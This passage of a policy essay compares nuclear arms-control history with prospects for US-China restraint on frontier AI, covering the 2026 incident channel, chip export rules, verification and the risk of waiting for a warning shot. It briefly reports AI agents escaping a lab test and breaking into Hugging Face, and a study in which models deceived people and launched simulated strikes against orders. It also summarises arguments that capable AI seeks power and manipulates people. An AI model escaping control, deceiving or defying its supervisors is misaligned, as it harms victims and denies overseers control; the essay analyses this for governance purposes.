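The disagreement over the name matters little, since China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording while continuing to use its own. The difference over Shenzhen is more important. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In the words that Rediff quotes, he doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but the public evidence for it comes only from the American side. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and better documented.

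The two governments can publish matching texts when they want to. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated the statement on nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the three governments' versions of the declaration differed mainly in the order of the names. AI was not among its main points.

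Neither government has proposed that both countries slow down. Bessent said in November that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". Trump claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, but the Chinese statements don't confirm this or include a call for a slower pace. Foreign Minister Wang Yi says in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) that the two countries should work together on developing AI as well as governing it, and discuss common rules and standards.

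Each side also suspects the other of using safety talks to compete. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under Biden, says Chinese officials did not want to negotiate about shared risks in good faith, and that their first priority was to catch up. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead.

### A chip rule on the day of the meeting

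On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released new restrictions on China's access to AI chips. They took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Earlier American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. But these companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which the rules covered much less clearly. The new rule requires an American licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the American government uses for chips.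 By Nvidia's published specifications, about 760 of its H200 chips would reach that limit. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials worried that buyers there would pass them on.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also the most prominent American advocate of the dialogue with China, so this was not simply one part of the American government undermining another. He evidently wanted to hold China back and talk to it about accidents at the same time.

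Bessent saw no contradiction, since two countries can compete and still agree that a human should approve a major attack. The nuclear rivals likewise built more missiles while keeping the hotline open. But the chip rule is meant to slow China, whereas restraint would require the United States to accept a limit on itself. If McGuire is right that China mainly wants chips, the United States has also tightened control over the most useful thing it could have offered in return for stronger limits.

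### How the channel compares with the 1963 hotline

The 1963 hotline didn't need a list of events that would trigger its use, because Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled the weapons they were worried about and could decide when to send a message. With AI, the first people to notice an emergency will probably work for a private company, so somebody has to tell them what to report.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about the threshold for using the channel. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the incident at Hugging Face, an American company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Judging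 by public accounts, none of the 2026 incidents clearly reached that level. Officials could stop paying attention if a low threshold produced too many messages, but with a high one the channel might go unused until after a disaster.

Triolo said both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Companies may also hesitate to report, because a useful account of an accident could reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Weapons inspections raised the same problem of exposing secrets. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides protected such information.

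The channel could be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. An American president might need to tell Xi, much as Johnson told Kosygin about the *Liberty* in 1967, that the agents in a Chinese power company's network had escaped from a laboratory and that no government had sent them. But the president would have to know this first, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify the agents as its own. Xi might also doubt the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one.

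Staffing is just as unsettled. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Before the September summit, Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had predicted that it would most likely produce a hotline, whose value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

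China also might not answer a call in a crisis. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, American officials struggled to get anyone in Beijing to take their calls. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart. Beijing said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials think a crisis line is most needed when relations are worst, while Chinese leaders have sometimes refused to talk in order to show displeasure.

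Xi's position may be changing. In Shenzhen he called for open channels and early consultation so that the major powers do not misjudge each other, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. Such statements are easy to make at a friendly summit, so his officials' behaviour in the next crisis will be better evidence.

### Less than a ban

The United States and China have agreed on only the least demanding of the four kinds of restraint, a communication link. It is less advanced than the hotline was in June 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union had already settled the technical details. The hotline was working ten weeks after that, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have announced that the incident channel is open, nearly ten weeks after the agreement of September 2026.

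The understanding on military decisions could be the beginning of a ban on one activity, but it is still too vague to count as one, because an officer on either side could not tell from it what is forbidden. It is also unclear whether either country has given anything up. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, and the understanding does not obviously prevent any of its work. Neither government has agreed to cap or reduce the computing power or capabilities of its AI systems.

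The incidents probably contributed something to the channel, since its purpose fits them closely and the American proposal became public only after they did. They had a much clearer effect on the companies, which gave up training time and a planned release. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain to the victims how their own agents had got loose, while the two governments were mostly learning about someone else's problem.

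## Do the conditions for nuclear restraint hold for AI?

Most of the conditions that accompanied nuclear restraint hold only in part for frontier AI. The American and Chinese governments can talk to each other, and both say they worry about losing control of AI systems. They could probably count each other's advanced chips, but nobody can yet reliably check what the chips are doing. An American president would also have to restrain private companies, which Kennedy did not have to do. With these gaps, a ban on one dangerous activity looks much easier to achieve than a cap on AI development as a whole.

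### Is the comparison a fair one?

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the missile limits of 1972, argued near the end of his life that nuclear history could guide leaders on AI. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union found common interests even while they competed. Both wanted to protect their citizens from fallout and to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries and terrorists. Kissinger and Allison thought the United States and China, then the only countries able to train the most sophisticated AI models, had a short time to prevent the most dangerous uses.

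They considered the differences at least as important as the similarities. These differences weaken the conditions for restraint. Private companies develop AI, and leaders may be unable to bind them. Software is hard to count, so inspectors may have little to inspect. The technology also changes too fast for negotiations that last decades, so a draft agreement may be out of date before anyone signs it.

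Some experts think the analogy does more harm than good. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) reports that they worry officials facing something unfamiliar will fall back on old policies and neglect the new ones that AI needs. McNamara himself thinks the parallels are useful within limits. The risk is clearest in proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not turning nuclear material into bombs. Its inspectors can measure uranium, but AI has nothing so easy to measure.

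Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to recommend AI policies. She concludes that the analogy can help even where the technologies differ, because researchers also use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies and get radical proposals taken seriously. Her defence is reasonable, but her review can't show how useful the analogy is overall. She included only works that draw on a nuclear case and make recommendations, and people who think the analogy is pointless seldom write such works.

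Comparing the conditions for restraint instead of the technologies partly avoids the problem that software is very different from uranium. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly because they would have exposed Soviet weakness, and a government with secret AI projects could refuse them for the same reason.

### Do both governments believe in the danger?

By 1963 nobody in either government disputed what a nuclear bomb would do to a city, though officials disagreed about how likely a war was. Physicists could calculate the effects, and both militaries had measured hundreds of explosions.

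Scientists have no such agreement about loss of control, in which AI systems act beyond human direction. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google in 2023, has given one of the best-known arguments for taking it seriously. As Eoin McNamara summarises it, an AI system pursues smaller goals on the way to its final task, and more power makes almost any task easier. A capable system might therefore seek power whatever its task, and manipulate people into giving up control without their noticing. Other experts see little hard evidence for this and expect serious accidents, such as a failure in the systems that run a country's infrastructure, but not a threat to human survival.

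Some experiments support Hinton's side, though only in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 AI models in which some deceived people without being told to and launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A sceptic can reply that producing text in a war game is different from controlling missiles. The break-ins of 2026 are harder to dismiss because the agents attacked real computers, but they did too little damage to settle an argument about catastrophe. The evidence is more like the evidence for nuclear winter than like the missiles in Cuba, because the worst outcome is still a forecast whose assumptions people can dispute.

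Experts who agree that the race is dangerous disagree about why. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate essays on the race to build AI that matches people at most mental work. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, fears a long period in which each country has to guess what the other can do, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety. James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that AI will free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and worries more about small groups making biological weapons. A government that agreed with Brundage would want to slow down, but one that agreed with Kreps might not.

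Governments are divided in much the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that it would be "game over" if the United States did not win in AI. Bessent also said the ultimate threat was that somebody might use AI to make something ten times worse than Covid. These fears are compatible, but both can lead people to conclude that America should win and then keep the technology away from everyone else. Ferguson thinks Chinese leaders have good reason to fear an American cyberattack while they are behind.

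The condition that both governments believe in the danger is therefore partly met. Their belief is strongest for misuse by criminals and terrorists, which neither wants. It is weaker for loss of control, which both mention but neither has yet treated as a reason to slow its own programme.

### What could an inspector see?

To train a frontier model, a company runs many thousands of specialised chips together in a large data centre, usually for weeks or months. The result is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that fits on a few hard drives. The chips and data centres are therefore much easier to monitor than the finished model.

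Satellites can detect large data centres, with their cooling equipment and power lines. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that China could make a dramatic push to build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts. Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, so a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which makes them easier to track. But unlike uranium, chips are not radioactive, so inspectors who lose track of a shipment cannot find it with a radiation detector.

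The entries in the table are judgements about what is possible now or might soon be.

| What a limit might cover | From abroad | With inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Rough estimates | Yes, at declared sites |
| Large data centres | Mostly | Yes |
| Size of a training run | Rough guesses | Perhaps, with new equipment |
| What a model can do | Usually only after release | Partly, by testing it |
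| Copies of a model | No | No reliable method |
| Military use of a model | Rarely | Only by exposing secrets |

Baker has worked out how governments might verify a limit on large training runs. Each country would declare its data centres, much as it now declares its nuclear material. Inspectors would count the chips and check them for tampering. Mechanisms built into the chips would show whether a training run had followed the rules, ideally without revealing a company's data or software. Intelligence agencies would look for chips at undeclared sites.

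The intrusion would have precedents. Nearly every country has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspection would be no higher than what countries already accept for nuclear material. But his optimism is conditional, because engineers still have to develop chip mechanisms that are secure, private and affordable.

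A further difficulty is that counting chips measures how much computing power a company uses, not how dangerous its model is. Brundage and Werner note that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power. Suppose better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year. Three years after a treaty fixed a limit, a company could legally train a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the governments signed. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, renegotiating each time.

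Governments could instead limit what models can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that stops training once a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill. Inspectors would then have to test the model itself, and a developer might hide an ability or add it later. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as those of neutrons from a warhead, that experts on both sides can confirm. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but they have no method that experts generally accept as conclusive.

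Jane Vaynman, whose work with Andrew Coe explains why inspections reveal too much, is more pessimistic. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are nearly identical and found throughout the economy and the armed forces. To make sure that a model had no military use, inspectors would need to see so much that they would learn industrial and military secrets.

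Baker could answer that a limit on training runs would apply to all models, so inspectors would not have to separate civilian from military ones. That is a good answer about checking, but each country would have to restrain its whole AI industry, which is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up some military uses. A ban on only those uses would be almost impossible to check.

To get around this, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading countries and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a technical marker. They compare this with long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the early 1960s. The superpowers later put missiles in hardened underground silos and left space rockets above ground, which made them easy to tell apart. But the silos also protected the missiles,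 so each military had its own reason to build them. A marker on military software would give its owner no such benefit, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave it off.

### Is there an AI equivalent of testing in the air?

By 1963 atmospheric testing was dangerous and visible from abroad, and weapon designers could do without it because they could test underground. The two governments could therefore ban it without inspectors and still develop new weapons. A limit on an AI activity that was also dangerous, visible and dispensable would have a good chance of being accepted, even if the other conditions held only in part.

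Very large training runs are a poor match because companies use them to make better models, even though they may be dangerous and governments can partly observe them. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic estimated that with tighter restrictions America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A cap on training would stop the leader from using that advantage or stop the follower from catching up, depending on where negotiators set it.

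Ferguson proposes limiting the public release of the most advanced models. He wants the companies to stop selling models to the public when criminals are certain to misuse them, and the two governments to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading. This limit would have some of the advantages of the 1963 test ban. Everyone can see a public release, and armies could keep using models withheld from the public, much as weapons designers kept testing underground. Anthropic has already shown that a company can hold back a model for a time, by giving Mythos to more than 50 large organisations instead of selling it to everyone.

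A ban on public release would cost the companies revenue from customers, which they need to pay for their data centres. It would also do nothing about accidents inside the companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so OpenAI would not have violated the ban.

A narrower agreement looks more promising. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. Like fallout, a dangerous model released this way would cross borders and could harm both the United States and China, whichever country it came from. The two countries could agree to ban the publication of weights above some level of danger while still letting companies sell supervised access, and neither army would lose much.

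Even this limit has weaknesses that the test ban did not. One illegal test in 1963 would have added a little fallout and left the other side time to respond, but one published model could do the harm. Experts would also have to agree on how to test models before release. And the ban might hurt China more, because several leading Chinese companies publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their best models. Chinese officials could reasonably see the ban as an American attempt to protect its companies' sales.

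Experts also disagree about whether a country that is behind will accept any limit. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that serious missile negotiations came only as the Soviet Union approached parity. It calls "absurd" the idea that either the United States or China would voluntarily restrain its AI development before an obvious plateau. Ferguson, however, thinks China should want limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

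The nuclear record supports each of them for a different kind of limit. Khrushchev accepted the test ban when the United States had several times as many warheads, so a weaker rival can agree to stop a particular activity. But in 1964 Moscow rejected a missile freeze that would have kept it behind, and it accepted a freeze in 1972 after catching up. China would probably also reject a cap on computing power that would keep it behind, especially while it believes it can still catch up.

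### Who could make the companies stop?

Kennedy had to win over the Joint Chiefs and two-thirds of the Senate, but his government owned all American nuclear weapons and decided when to test them. Private companies own the leading American AI models. According to Ferguson, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. An order Trump signed in June asked some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release, but compliance was voluntary. Ferguson puts the budget of the government centre that deals with AI standards at $10 million, less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top company.

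This is mostly a lack of will. The chip rule of November 2026 shows that the US government can order companies to give up business when it wants to hold China back. It could use similar powers to limit what American companies build or release, though some limits might need a new law.

The money at stake would make limits on AI politically difficult. In Ferguson's scenario, four large technology companies spend $9 trillion on AI over five years. A 10 percent return would require $900 billion in annual profit, which he estimates would take about $2.7 trillion in revenue. A company with that much to recover would fight any limit that delayed its next product. It might accept a limit that also bound its competitors, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies have joined restrictive groups before to win government business or avoid losing access to markets. Voters could also help. Ferguson cites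 a poll in which 76 percent of Americans, including almost 80 percent of Trump voters, thought AI needed regulation.

Xi could agree to limits without a Senate vote, and he probably has more power over Chinese companies than a US president has over American ones. But outsiders would find it harder to learn whether he had used that power, so his promise would not be more believable just because he could make it more easily.

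American promises have a different weakness, which is that a new president can abandon them. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections under a 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, under a new president, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied. American AI policy has also changed with the president. President Biden introduced binding safety rules for AI companies by executive order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether a limit on AI would last beyond the next American election.

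Neither leader can bind people who already have a model's weights. Anthropic estimated that open-weight models, foreign programmes and others beyond its control would match Mythos within six to 18 months. If that is right, an agreement that still allowed open-weight releases would contain the danger only briefly, even if every large company in both countries obeyed it.

### A channel but no draft

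A private channel comes closest to holding as a condition. In November, however, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the line for incidents, according to the Russian state news report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

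Many limits on AI have been proposed, but no public draft has been through both governments. In August 1962, before the missile crisis, the American and British governments presented two alternative test-ban treaties to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, one complete and one limited. AI negotiators would have to start by agreeing on what counts as a frontier model.

The talks could begin with a smaller step, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technology required close cooperation and much trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. General advice on testing should therefore be fairly easy to share, but the methods that reveal most about a model's weaknesses will be harder to share.

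### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", a visible AI disaster that most people survive. Such a disaster would settle the argument over whether the danger was real, much as the missile crisis did for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Although waiting for one is attractive because it needs no agreement in advance, it is a poor plan, since nobody can choose the disaster's size or timing, or how governments will interpret it.

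Governments raced to build nuclear weapons even though they agreed about the danger. Hiroshima had shown everyone what atomic bombs did, which was a clearer warning than AI is ever likely to provide. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

A warning shot might also come too late. The test ban took more than nine months to conclude after the missile crisis, even though a draft was ready. ChinaTalk observes that a new nuclear capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield, whereas new AI capabilities appear every few months. Several more powerful models might be in use before negotiators finished. And if the first serious accident gets out of control, there will have been no warning.

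Either government might mistake an accident for an attack by the other, and the company responsible may need days to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did in July. A leader who already expected an attack would find it hard to believe that the event was an accident.

A shock could also speed up the race. Soviet officials used the humiliation in Cuba to argue for more missiles, and an AI disaster could persuade each country that it needed better AI to defend itself. Brundage and Werner worry about an AI version of the missile crisis, in which Beijing comes to believe that American AI threatens Communist Party rule. They think Beijing might then hurry its plans to invade Taiwan or attack the supply of chips. Such a crisis would be hard to end because a company that promised to delete a model could not prove that it had kept no copy, whereas Khrushchev could load his missiles onto ships where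 American aircraft could photograph them.

One small experiment tested whether a vivid crisis changes people's views on international cooperation. American participants imagined that they were president and had to decide whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. The scenario did not significantly change their views, but this is weak evidence. With only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, and most participants already favoured cooperation, which left little room for their support to rise. Reading a story is also very different from spending 13 days in the White House expecting a war. In the scenario, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorised the attack, though each figure may rest on about ten people. At most, this suggests that people who favour cooperation in principle may still choose force in a crisis.

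The best reply to these objections is that the result of a shock depends largely on preparation. The missile crisis led to a test ban partly because diplomats had already written one. Baker also cites Iraq, which came close to building a bomb during the years when international inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries had declared. When Iraq's secret programme came to light, governments greatly strengthened an inspection system that already had staff, methods and a legal basis. Baker recommends the same approach for AI, starting with a limited system of checks that governments could extend quickly once they wanted to.

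The American plan of 1946 failed even though experts had worked it out in detail. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet government saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A plan for use after an AI disaster could fail for the same reason if Washington writes it alone, so Chinese experts need to help write it.

Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a useful precedent. American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground explosion at the other country's test site. The American and Chinese governments could try something similar with a harmless training run. Each would let the other's experts test whether their equipment could measure the size of the run without revealing the secrets of the company training the model. The governments could do this without first agreeing on a limit.
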